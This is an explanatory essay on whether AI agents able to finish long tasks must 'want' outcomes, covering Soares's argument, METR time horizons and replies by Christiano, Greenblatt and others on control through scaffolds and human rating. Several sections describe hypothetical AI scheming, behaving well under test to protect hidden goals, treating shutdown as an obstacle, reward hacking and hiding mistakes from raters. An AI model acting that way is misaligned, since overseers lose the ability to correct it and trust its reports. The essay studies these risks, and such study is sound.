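# Whether AI systems must want things, in the behavioural sense, to finish long tasks

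## What it means for a machine to want something

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of it. Developers turn a model into an agent by letting it run commands, read the results and act again. Agents now write software, run experiments and look for security holes in tasks that would take a person hours or days. The longer the task, the more often something goes wrong that nobody planned for, and a person or a program then has to correct it.

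In November 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argued that a system able to finish long tasks in an unpredictable world must keep steering back toward some target. He said that such a system therefore "wants" the target, in a sense that concerns only behaviour. Critics reply that systems can finish long tasks through learned habits, surrounding software, repeated tries and human checks, with no single objective in the model. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

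### Long tasks and how METR measures them

A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another. It usually takes a skilled person hours or more, and early choices matter much later. A large amount of work does not qualify if it can be split into independent parts. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, explains on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one without talking to each other. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

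Suppose an agent has to move a company's billing records into a new database. Halfway through, a third of the copied invoices turn out to have the wrong month because the old system stored dates in two formats. This is an obstacle, which here means an event the plan did not account for, after which the next planned step no longer leads to the result.

To measure how long a task an agent can manage, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do each task as fast as they can. For most tasks the length is the geometric mean of their successful times; for some, METR falls back on expert estimates. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

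ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and METR fits a and b to each agent's record. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, where ln t = a/b. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that proposed the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

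The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

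By May 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's test to measure. That month METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR posted a notice saying that measurements above that length are unreliable. The problem had begun with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66. METR's David Rein called that measurement "extremely noisy", as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

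METR has since added much longer tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update on the new suite, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Because these figures are secondhand, they deserve less trust than the May estimate, which is itself a lower bound.

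METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

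Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work anyone would rely on. At 80%, the horizon of Mythos Preview falls to about 4 hours on the chart that Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Taken at face value, a horizon of 16 hours at 50% (even odds) and 4 hours at 80% (odds of four to one) means that the odds of finishing a task halve each time its length doubles.

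METR's measure bears on wanting because its tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, so the agent is given its goal in full. Lee points out that in much human work, the goal may shift along the way, and people may disagree at the end about whether the job was done well. Models do worse on such work. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research without help.

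The other feature is that METR scores only whether a run succeeds, so a run that went to plan scores the same as one in which the agent recovered from six setbacks. A long horizon is therefore evidence that an agent can get through long tasks, but it doesn't show how. METR offered an early clue in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

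### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, offers a test that an outside observer can apply: an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. He adapts an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to illustrate this. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself into the wall, people might well talk about its goals, whatever they believed about how it worked inside.

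Reaching an outcome once is weak evidence of wanting under this test, since a rock that rolls downhill also reaches the bottom. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes an imaginary rock that keeps changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines on its way down. That rock would be behaving as if it wanted to be lower. Strong chess programs already pass the test within the game, since they reach checkmate however their opponents move.

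Steering is the technical word for what the swerving rock and the chess program do. It means choosing actions to bring about a particular outcome and revising them after surprises.

Steering comes in degrees, and a thermostat is near the bottom of the scale. It switches on the heating when the house falls below 70°F and the cooling when it rises above 74°F. This keeps the house in the same temperature range in January and July, with the windows open or shut, which is a little like wanting. Yet the device may be just two strips of metal that bend as they warm and trip a switch. It does not predict what the heater will do, search among possible actions, or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely without detecting the fault.

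A beaver mending a dam does better. If the first twigs are rotten and snap, it can probably learn to avoid similar-looking twigs and fetch others. *The Road to Wanting* presents this as a modest guess. Creatures such as the digger wasp fall between the two, with routines that can look purposeful until someone interferes with them.

Soares says that whether a machine wants something "isn't an all-or-nothing question". It is therefore more useful to ask how much trouble an agent can run into and still finish moving the billing records than to ask whether it wants to finish. An agent that reruns a failed copy until it works is somewhat like a thermostat. One that notices the two date formats, writes a converter and repairs the invoices already copied can steer towards the outcome through a wider range of problems. An agent that also finds a backup and continues when the old server disappears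 overnight has a wider range still.

The definition is deliberately limited to behaviour and does not imply that the system feels anything or is conscious. *Learning to Want*, from If Anyone Builds It, leaves open whether AIs will have desires like those of people ("Maybe it will, or maybe it won't") and uses "wants" only to describe how they behave. Soares expects the particulars of human emotion to be "fiddly details" that will not recur in machines.

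The behavioural definition doesn't imply any particular mechanism. A system could meet it by holding an explicit description of the outcome and planning toward it, or by having thousands of learned responses that happen to favour the same outcome. The two kinds of system may look identical in every condition anyone has tried, but they could behave differently in untried ones, and much of the later argument is about that possibility.

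### The model and the system around it

The foresight behind a thermostat that holds a house at 72°F belongs to the engineer who designed it, though an observer might credit the device. *The Road to Wanting* treats confusing a machine with its designers as a basic mistake in reasoning about AI, and gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, not its engineers, searched through chess moves and steered the board. The machine was not pursuing the scientific fame and promotion that the engineers wanted.

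The same care is needed with a language model, because on its own a model only receives text and returns text, and then the call ends. The scaffold keeps a job going for hours. It is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes, runs tools and tests, and decides when to stop. People usually write the instructions and check the work at certain points.

At a checkpoint, a person or a program inspects the work and decides whether and how it continues. In the billing example, a script might compare invoice totals in the old and new databases at one checkpoint and send the agent back if they differ. At another, an accountant might read fifty converted invoices before anyone switches the old system off.

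The whole system consists of the model, its instructions, its scaffold and the people who check its work. METR's horizons already describe more than a bare model, since METR chooses a scaffold for each agent and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. The choice of scaffold can matter a good deal. On ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office and household tasks, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. According to UA.News's *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the choice of model generally made more difference than the choice of scaffold, but the scaffold mattered more as the models got stronger.

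Marcus thinks that much of the recent gain on METR's chart likely comes from code interpreters, verification and other such tools, and that we can't tell from the chart whether it does. ShellBench partly supports him, but the choice of model also mattered there, so the scaffold doesn't explain everything.

### Three questions that debaters run together

Success at long tasks may not require steering. Perhaps an agent could move the billing records by following a long enough recipe without revising it. Soares says that the link between long-horizon success and wanting is "almost tautological", and the next section covers his reasoning. Whether he is right depends partly on how many surprises a task contains, since an agent doesn't need to be able to recover if everything goes to plan.

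The steering may come from the model or from other parts of the system. If the comparison script catches the wrong months and an engineer then tells the agent about the two date formats, the records arrive safely and the project as a whole has steered toward the outcome. But the model may only have written the code it was asked for at each turn. Or it may have noticed the problem by itself, and the script merely confirmed the repair. The finished database looks the same in both cases, so we can tell them apart only with a record of the run or an experiment that removes one part of the system.

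An agent that does all its own steering need not have a lasting goal beyond its assigned task. It might stop working on invoices once the job is over, and steer just as hard toward something else the next morning because its instructions have changed. Such a system is retargetable. Another system might pursue some outcome of its own across many assignments, with each assignment at most a means to that outcome.

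Soares thinks the outcome is very unlikely to be the one the developers trained for. He compares the case with human evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced creatures who want good meals and warm nights and who invented contraception. But a mismatch of this kind is not in itself a lasting goal. An agent might learn a slightly wrong idea of what counts as a finished migration and hold it only while it is migrating something.

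A lasting goal matters to the worry that an AI might behave well in training as a strategy for its own ends, which researchers call scheming. An agent whose aims end with the task gains nothing later by looking good now. If its goal outlasts the task, behaving well under test would help keep developers from altering it before it could act on that goal. To such an agent, an attempt to shut it down would be, in Soares's words, "just another obstacle".

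## The argument that long tasks require steering toward an outcome

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that models that learn to do long tasks will also start to look as if they want things. Success without the wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He was responding to some people who, by late 2023, were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and asking when the researchers who had expected goal-driven machines would change their minds. Soares pointed out that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or writing a series of novels full of foreshadowing. He thinks the models' apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks are more or less the same fact.

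### From surprises to steering

Soares describes a long task as an attempt to bring a complicated world into a particular state that is hard to reach. The world is large, much of it is out of sight, and unexpected events keep happening, so whoever does the task will have to change the plan along the way, probably many times. Each new plan has to aim at the same result, because an agent that picks a new aim whenever something goes wrong will rarely achieve its original one. A system that does all this brings about one outcome despite many obstacles, which is all that Soares means by wanting.

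The condition that the agent keep the same aim is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent moving the billing records finds the two date formats and spends the rest of the afternoon tidying the old database. It has dealt with the obstacle intelligently and may have done something useful, but the new database is still missing a third of its invoices.

*The Problem*, a later statement from Soares's institute, MIRI, lists two things that an agent needs: skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, and a disposition to keep pursuing the objective without getting distracted or giving up. Its example of a system with both is Stockfish, the strongest chess program. But a system can have the skill without much of the disposition. A chatbot may explain well how to repair the invoices and then do nothing more until someone types another message. Good advice about obstacles is therefore weak evidence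 of the kind of wanting that Soares has in mind.

### Why nobody can write the whole plan in advance

An agent would not need to steer if its plan included a response to every possible surprise, since it could just follow the plan. Soares had argued before the 2023 post that such a plan is impossible for most difficult projects.

He asks us to imagine a biologist running experiments, where each experiment depends on the result of the last. To write a plan in advance that works without the biologist, someone would have to specify what to do after every possible sequence of results. If each experiment can come out five ways, ten experiments in a row give almost ten million branches, and twenty give about 95 trillion.

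Unlimited paper wouldn't solve this, because the right response to a strange result is often to rethink what is going on. Whoever writes the plan would have to do that rethinking for every result that might turn up, most of which never will, while a biologist running the experiment only has to think about the results she gets. Soares therefore sees a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan, since "run the experiment and make sense of it" is a short instruction that only something able to reason can carry out.

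Soares used this point against a proposal to build only "oracles", AIs that answer questions and never act. Suppose someone asks an oracle how to do something very difficult. It may fail to find a plan, or run out of memory or time. If it succeeds, either its plan includes running another reasoner on the spot, or the oracle needs a steady supply of observations and returns one action at a time. Either way, a reasoner is at work throughout the project, and people have to care about where it is steering.

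The argument rules out a giant table of responses, but it has less force against short rules that cover many cases. Chess books advise players to capture toward the centre and to leave the pawns around the king alone, and a few such rules apply to millions of positions without listing any of them. Nobody beats a grandmaster with this advice alone, but the size of the tree doesn't settle how far a large collection of learned rules can go. Soares also allows that some great achievements may not need reasoning on the spot, and says a cure for cancer might come from an enormous amount of fast trial and error.

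### A task with 200 steps

Some simple arithmetic shows why recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose that a task has 200 steps, that each step has a 2% chance of an obstacle, and that the obstacles are independent of each other. These numbers are invented. On average the agent will meet four obstacles. An agent with a fixed plan finishes only if it meets none:

0.98^200 ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%

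Now take a planner that recovers from 95% of obstacles. It fails at a given step only if an obstacle arrives and the recovery also fails, which has a chance of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Its chance of finishing is:

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82, or about 82%

The gap depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Agent | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 67% | 1.8% | about 2 in a billion |
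| Recovers from 80% of obstacles | 92% | 45% | 1.8% |
| Recovers from 95% of obstacles | 98% | 82% | 37% |

A fixed plan is reasonable for the 20-step task. At 1,000 steps, even the planner that recovers from 95% of obstacles usually fails, so an agent would need to recover from even more of them. This fits Soares's view that wanting comes in degrees and grows with the difficulty of the task. The arithmetic also supports his condition that the agent keep the same aim. If one recovery in four leaves the planner working toward something else, its chance of finishing the original 200-step task drops from 82% to about 32%.

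But these calculations don't depend on whether the model itself does the recovering. Suppose the model alone recovers from 60% of obstacles, which would give it a 20% chance of finishing. If a comparison script and an engineer catch seven out of every eight obstacles the model misses, the whole system recovers from 95% and finishes 82% of the time. It would finish just as often if the script and the engineer did all the recovering at that 95% rate. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt base their replies to Soares on this point, and the next section covers them.

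A system can also reach 82% without recovering from obstacles. If the chance of an obstacle falls from 2% to 0.1% per step, the fixed plan does as well as the planner did. Factories work roughly like this, since engineers make the surroundings so regular that a machine repeating one motion rarely meets a surprise. Alternatively, running the fixed plan about 96 times gives an 82% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, if the attempts are independent. This is only useful if there is a way to identify a successful attempt.

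Neither method helps with the billing records. The old database has two date formats, so every run of the same plan would fail at the same place. Repetition helps with random failures but much less with a mistaken assumption in the plan.

By the same arithmetic, METR's time horizons could grow without better steering. An agent that makes fewer mistakes of its own will meet fewer obstacles, so it can finish longer tasks even if its ability to recover hasn't improved.

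### Tasks with few surprises

Soares's argument fits some long tasks better than others. His example of foreshadowing is weak, because a novelist can decide on the ending, write it down, and drop hints in the chapters before it. Even if the book is very long, nothing happens during the writing that upsets the plan.

Design is a more serious difficulty for him. Suppose engineers give an AI the specification for a rocket engine, and it returns a complete drawing in one go, as a chatbot would answer a question. The engineers build a prototype, and it cracks. They find that the specification left something out, correct it and ask again. Over a year the project overcomes many obstacles, but the engineers have kept it on course, with the model answering a series of separate questions.

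Defenders of the argument can reply that a good design takes several attempts. A designer tries an idea, works out that it would overheat, drops it and tries something else. This resembles a traveller changing route after finding a bridge closed, except that the designer finds the obstacles by calculation. The reply is convincing for human designers. Whether it holds for machines depends on how much a large network can do in one pass, and models now produce some things that way that people manage only after long reflection.

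Even a model that revises its drawing fifty times may be steering only toward a drawing that meets the specification, while the engineers want a working rocket. The model would then have a want in Soares's behavioural sense, but one that stops when the drawing is done.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in their later work. The If Anyone Builds It page *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* considers whether an AI could solve three increasingly difficult medical problems without a strong tendency to persist. For Alzheimer's disease they answer "Possibly", since a few simple drug discoveries might be enough. Cancer seems more likely to need persistence, though they say it is hard to be sure. Ageing seems to require an AI that is dogged and strategic enough to understand biochemistry very deeply. If so, the need for persistence depends on how much a task surprises whoever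 attempts it, and the number of hours it takes is only a rough guide to that.

### Drivers, wasps and mice

The 2023 post has little on how an AI would come to steer when nobody programs it to. Yudkowsky and Soares address this in chapter 3 of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the website If Anyone Builds It goes into more detail. They say training for success favours steering because steering generalises, and compare two drivers.

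Suppose one driver memorises the turns for each journey, with rules like "sharp left at the gas station", while another learns the street map. A town with 50 destinations has 2,450 possible journeys between them, and the first driver needs a separate list of turns for each, while one map covers them all. If a road closes, the first driver's list is useless from that point on, but the second driver can use the map to find another route. By the same reasoning, training an AI on many different tasks should push it from memorised responses toward a model of the world, a way of searching for plans, and something that scores the outcomes.

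The comparison makes a good case that long tasks require planning, but a weaker one that they require lasting goals. A taxi driver who knows every street can take any passenger anywhere, and she has no reason to resist if the passenger changes his mind halfway. The same knowledge makes her both reliable and easy to redirect. If the part of an AI that scores outcomes takes its standard from the instructions, then better planning makes the AI better at following them, including when they change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that part to acquire standards of its own, which is a separate claim.

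The argument's other support comes from evolution. Natural selection is a blind process that rewards results, and it has repeatedly produced animals that behave as if they want things. The website begins with a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then pulls the cricket inside. While she was inspecting, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported the same response forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in.

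That second wasp seems to have learned from failure, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that she may only have been following a slightly less rigid set of rules. Their argument requires only that the less rigid behaviour got the cricket into the burrow. They also argue that, because brains use a lot of energy, a mouse would still have a brain as small as a spider's if flexible behaviour had been useless below the human level. Mice have larger brains, so even a little planning must be worth the energy it takes, and a process that selects for results can move toward steering by small steps.

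Critics doubt that AI will follow the same path. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) grants that a crafty, sentient AI set on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, says that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers both the drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. Boudry says that evolved drives stay the same in every situation and come with a deep impulse for self-preservation, whereas a language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

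Boudry's observation is accurate, but an agent can sit idle between jobs and still steer strongly toward an outcome during one, as Deep Blue did when it played a chess match. His point therefore counts against lasting goals but not against the argument about single tasks.

Animals and AI agents also differ in how much outside help they can get. A wild animal mostly has to recover from trouble by itself. A wasp has no engineer to correct it, so selection could only reward steering inside the wasp. AI developers can put some of the steering in the software around the model and some in people. The analogy with evolution gets stronger as developers train models to finish long jobs unattended and score only the final result, because the model then has to recover from trouble much as an animal does.

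### A different target, and the off switch

Soares adds two claims that go well beyond long tasks. One is that the AI's target need not be the one its developers trained it on, and he offers "even less argument" for this than for the rest. His human example, of warm nights and contraception, shows that such a mismatch can happen, but he needs further premises to conclude that it will happen in AI.

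Several different targets can produce the same behaviour during training. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that training on external behaviour does not determine many features of an agent's goal. Suppose developers train an agent on database migrations and score each run by whether the invoice totals match. An agent that aims for correct records and one that aims for matching totals will both score well. They will behave differently only when some invoices are missing and a fake entry would make the totals match.

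Soares's argument also assumes that training has no strong tendency toward the target the developers intended. This is much harder to establish, because developers can do things that natural selection could not. They can look for the fake entries, add such cases to the training, and write the intended target into the instructions. The main disagreement is whether these measures are enough for very capable systems, and an argument about obstacles can't settle that.

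His other claim is that an AI will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. MIRI argues in more detail that almost any goal is more likely to be achieved if the AI keeps running, so the AI has a reason to resist an off switch even if it has no survival instinct. It has a similar reason to resist changes to its goals, because an AI with new goals would stop working toward the old ones.

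Resisting shutdown requires more than skill at overcoming obstacles. The agent has to understand that the person reaching for the switch will affect the outcome. Stockfish lacks that kind of understanding: it can answer any legal move, but it will do nothing if someone tips the board over, because it can respond only to moves in the game. The agent also needs some means of resisting, and a target that makes no allowance for an engineer's decision to stop it. An agent whose target is "Move the records, and stop if an engineer tells you to" can still work through any number of wrong dates in the records.

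MIRI answers that nobody can neatly separate useful persistence from the dangerous kind, since "power-seeking" in one setting is "good hustle" in another. People do separate them, though imperfectly. A builder works around a late delivery of bricks but stops when the client cancels the house. The claim about shutdown therefore depends on whether training can teach an AI this distinction well enough that it holds in situations the training never covered. A later section examines incidents in which agents worked around restrictions, which are evidence on this question.

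### How much is true by definition

Soares calls his main claim nearly a tautology, which is fair given his definitions. If wanting means reaching an outcome despite many obstacles, and a long task is one with many obstacles, then a system that reliably finishes long tasks wants to finish them. This follows without any experiment. By the same definitions, a payroll department wants to pay people, because it does so every month despite illness, broken software and bank holidays.

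But we can't use a statement that is true by definition to predict what a system will do in untested conditions. Soares makes claims of very different strength in his post. He says in the title that long-task ability "correlates" with wanting, and in the text that separating them would be close to a contradiction. His warning about shutdown is a prediction about future machines, and that prediction can be false even if the definition is good.

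Some of what remains can be tested. Researchers could go through the records of long runs, count the surprises, and check whether the original plan would have worked without changes. They could also insert obstacles unlike any in training and see whether agents with longer horizons recover more often than those with shorter ones. If they did not, Soares could still say that the original tasks were too predictable to count. A fair test would therefore require both sides to agree beforehand on which tasks count as surprising, and the 2023 post gives no way to decide that.

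In his review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restates the main claim as a duality. He says that language models don't seem to be trying hard to accomplish long-term goals autonomously, which relieves people who worry about AI. Investors who would like an AI that can found and run companies as well as Jeff Bezos want someone to fix it. Byrnes says the investors can't get that ability without the goal-seeking that worries the first group, so progress for the investors is bad news for the worriers.

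His second example of the pattern is that people praise an AI for finding unexpected solutions but complain when it finds an unexpected way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

The duality makes the point more clearly than the original post does, partly because of the word "autonomously". If an agent works through the night with nobody watching, all the recovery has to come from the model and its scaffold, whereas an engineer who looks in every hour can do some of it. Byrnes's version is about the unattended case, where the 200-step arithmetic most strongly supports Soares's argument.

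Byrnes nevertheless voted against including the post in a collection of the best writing of 2023. He finds its points obvious to anyone who already knows that companies are trying to build autonomous agents, that a wide range of goals give an AI reason to resist interference, and that training can instil the wrong goal. He also complains that it ignores the known reasons for hope. An AI might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, as people can, and the wish for integrity might win when the two conflict. Developers might design an AI's wants so that treachery doesn't become attractive in unfamiliar situations, though Byrnes is sceptical that one method for doing this would work in practice. Or, despite economic pressure, they could keep people in the loop rather than build AIs that do long tasks on their own.

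## The reply that the steering can sit in instructions, software and people

Keeping people in the loop, as Byrnes suggests, only works if something other than the model can do part of the steering on a long task. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the now-standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, had already replied along these lines in the comments under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He also expects more powerful AI systems to be more likely to want things in the behavioural sense, but he thinks Soares overstates the connection between such wanting and long tasks.

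### Asking for one action at a time

Christiano describes a system that is good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" In the billing example, the scaffold would describe the state of the two databases and ask which action would best move the records to the new one. It would carry out the answer, describe the result and ask again. When a third of the invoices turned up with the wrong month, the next description would include this, and the best action would be to write a date converter. After a few hundred questions the records would be in the new database, though the system had only answered one question at a time.

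Soares's point about oracles applies here, since people still have to care where such a system is steering. Christiano's reply gives them a way to find out by changing the question. Suppose the company cancels the migration at step 120, and the scaffold starts prompting the system for the action that would best restore the old database. A system that is only good at predicting what actions lead to will explain how to undo its own work, whereas one that wants the migration will give poor advice about undoing it, or advice that happens to leave the new database running.

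Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, sees no important difference between asking such a question once and asking it again whenever something changes. If one answer doesn't show that the system wants the distant result, it isn't obvious why two hundred answers would.

Another commenter pointed out that a person can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares replied that Soares accepts this, and claims only that a system that can do X must want something, which need not be X. In the defender's view, the person has other wants that making the plans serves. The defender thought that an AI able to answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably also have goals, and that "answer questions" was unlikely to be the main one. The defender is right about Soares's claim, but the prediction about AI relies heavily on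 the human case. People have needs before anyone asks them anything, and the two sides disagree about whether training gives a network anything comparable.

### Two meanings of "want"

Christiano thinks the argument that long tasks lead to danger gets most of its force from a change in what "want" means, and he calls this a "sleight of hand". The argument can be written as five steps:

1. A system that reliably finishes long tasks brings about the assigned outcome despite many obstacles.
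2. To bring about an outcome despite many obstacles is to want it.
3. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks wants something.
4. A system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures that stand in its way.
5. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks will undermine tests and safety measures that stand in its way.

The meaning changes between steps 3 and 4. Let g be the outcome that the instructions name, let s be the circumstances, including any obstacles, and let R(g, s) be the outcome that the system brings about. A system that does what people ask, whatever happens along the way, satisfies:

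R(g, s) = g, for most g and s

A system with a fixed aim, w, satisfies:

R(g, s) = w, for most g and s

Success on assigned tasks is evidence that the result follows the instructions, but the danger in step 4 comes from a result that stays the same when the instructions change. No system can produce both kinds of result if people ask it for many different things. Christiano says that if an AI's wants come from its prompt, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt.

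Soares doesn't specify in his definition whether a new instruction counts as an obstacle. If it does, "want" can keep the same meaning throughout, but step 3 no longer follows, because successfully moving the billing records doesn't show that an agent would carry on after the company cancelled the job. If a new instruction isn't an obstacle, steps 1 to 3 hold, but step 4 needs a separate argument.

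Such an argument might start from agents that are easy to redirect between jobs but not during them. An agent might accept any assignment but, once it has started, treat a change of instructions as an obstacle. Training could produce this by accident if instructions never changed partway through a job. Step 4 would then be true for the length of each job, and longer jobs would give it more time to matter. Developers could train against this by cancelling some practice jobs partway through.

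Christiano thinks the danger is more likely to come from reward, the score that a system receives in training. He says a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. That aim would stay the same whatever the instructions were. One commenter was confused by the objection, because this view looked like a stronger version of Soares's own. The difference is that Christiano links the want to general competence rather than to the length of tasks. He therefore thinks that each new model provides evidence, and that people who expected AIs to become agents should already have changed their minds somewhat.

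He also asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do before it became "want-y", and guessed that the answer would be something like going to the moon. A defender offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere, which was to train a model only on text written before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it invents later thinkers' indirect answers. That would measure original thought but tell us little about wanting, as Soares partly admitted.

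Changing the question is also a limited test, because it can catch crude fixed aims but would miss a system that was scheming. Such a system might have R = g in every situation anyone has tried and R = w in one that nobody has tried. If it gained by looking cooperative, it would explain how to restore the old database as helpfully as any other system.

### Whether a controllable want is still a want

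A commenter whom others call Daniel K., apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted most of this but still sided with Soares. He agreed that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be "super safe", but said it would still count as wanting things. Soares's title says that long-task ability correlates with wanting, and doesn't mention "hidden uncontrollable wanting". The commenter would first establish the correlation and then ask whether people will be able to see and control the wants of AIs that do long tasks better than humans.

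Kokotajlo is right about the definition. If "wanting" meant "wanting uncontrollably", we would have no word for an agent that works hard toward whatever it has been told to do. But his reading makes Soares's post a weaker answer to the people it was addressed to. They knew that a prompted model would suggest ways around obstacles, but they hadn't seen a model with preferences about its own training, or preferences that stayed the same over time. One reply to Kokotajlo was that, on his reading, a better post would show language model agents achieving goals and warn that this would become scary if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the pitch he already gave people.

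By then they agreed on most of the facts about the agents of 2023 but disagreed about whether those facts would stay true. Greenblatt had thought such agents had no hidden aims, because people wrote the prompts and scaffolds and understood why they worked, and because anyone could read an agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Kokotajlo was studying what happens when that written reasoning becomes misleading, for example when a model uses euphemisms while considering whether its goals match its developers'.

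Greenblatt also said his argument would no longer be reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts score, rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. AI companies have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make agents better at long jobs, so by his own standard his argument is weaker now than when he made it.

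Human goals suggest that temporary wants are at least possible. One commenter noted that some of their wants, such as food and warmth, had lasted since birth, while many others had formed and faded without prompting any effort to preserve them. The commenter compared these temporary wants to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes, without trying to survive, when they aren't. Someone objected that the owner probably wants money and status, and that those wants persist. An AI's assignments could be like the pie business. If so, we would need to know whether the network has anything like the owner's lasting wants. On Christiano's account, reward is the obvious candidate.

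### Managers and short-sighted employees

Greenblatt thinks we can build systems that achieve long-run goals without their main components wanting any such goal, and he says this is common in corporations. He compares such a component to a short-sighted employee whom a manager keeps redirecting. The employee only needs to care about doing the current piece of work well, while the manager cares about results years away.

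He also describes how to train such an employee. If an AI has a six-month objective, a person can review one hour of its work and rate how good those actions seem for that objective. An AI trained this way is more likely to want actions that the rater will approve of than to want the objective itself. Six months contains about 1,040 working hours at 40 hours a week, so this method can provide many ratings to learn from, while scoring only the final result would provide one.

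The comparison holds for work that a manager can judge as it happens. A bricklayer can build a good hospital wall without caring about medicine, because an inspector can check whether the wall is straight. When the plans change, the bricklayer builds a different wall.

Hourly rating works less well when the quality of a step shows only much later. In the first hour of the billing migration, the agent may copy invoices quickly and get an excellent rating because nobody has noticed the two date formats. Greenblatt accepts that working for hourly ratings would differ considerably from the best way of reaching the long-run goal. He regards this as part of the safety benefit, since the AI learns to satisfy the rater rather than pursue the distant outcome by any means available. He leaves open how much this would reduce performance.

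Another commenter doubted that Greenblatt could find a corporation that reached its goals without its members wanting things, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Greenblatt agreed that employees would want some things, but thought these wants need not extend far into the future, and that the danger depends a lot on how far they do. This seems right to me about AI, but employees are a poor example because they care about their careers and pensions, and may hide a mistake until after a promotion. An AI that cares only about its next rating might hide a mistake for an hour, but it has little reason to plan a deception lasting months.

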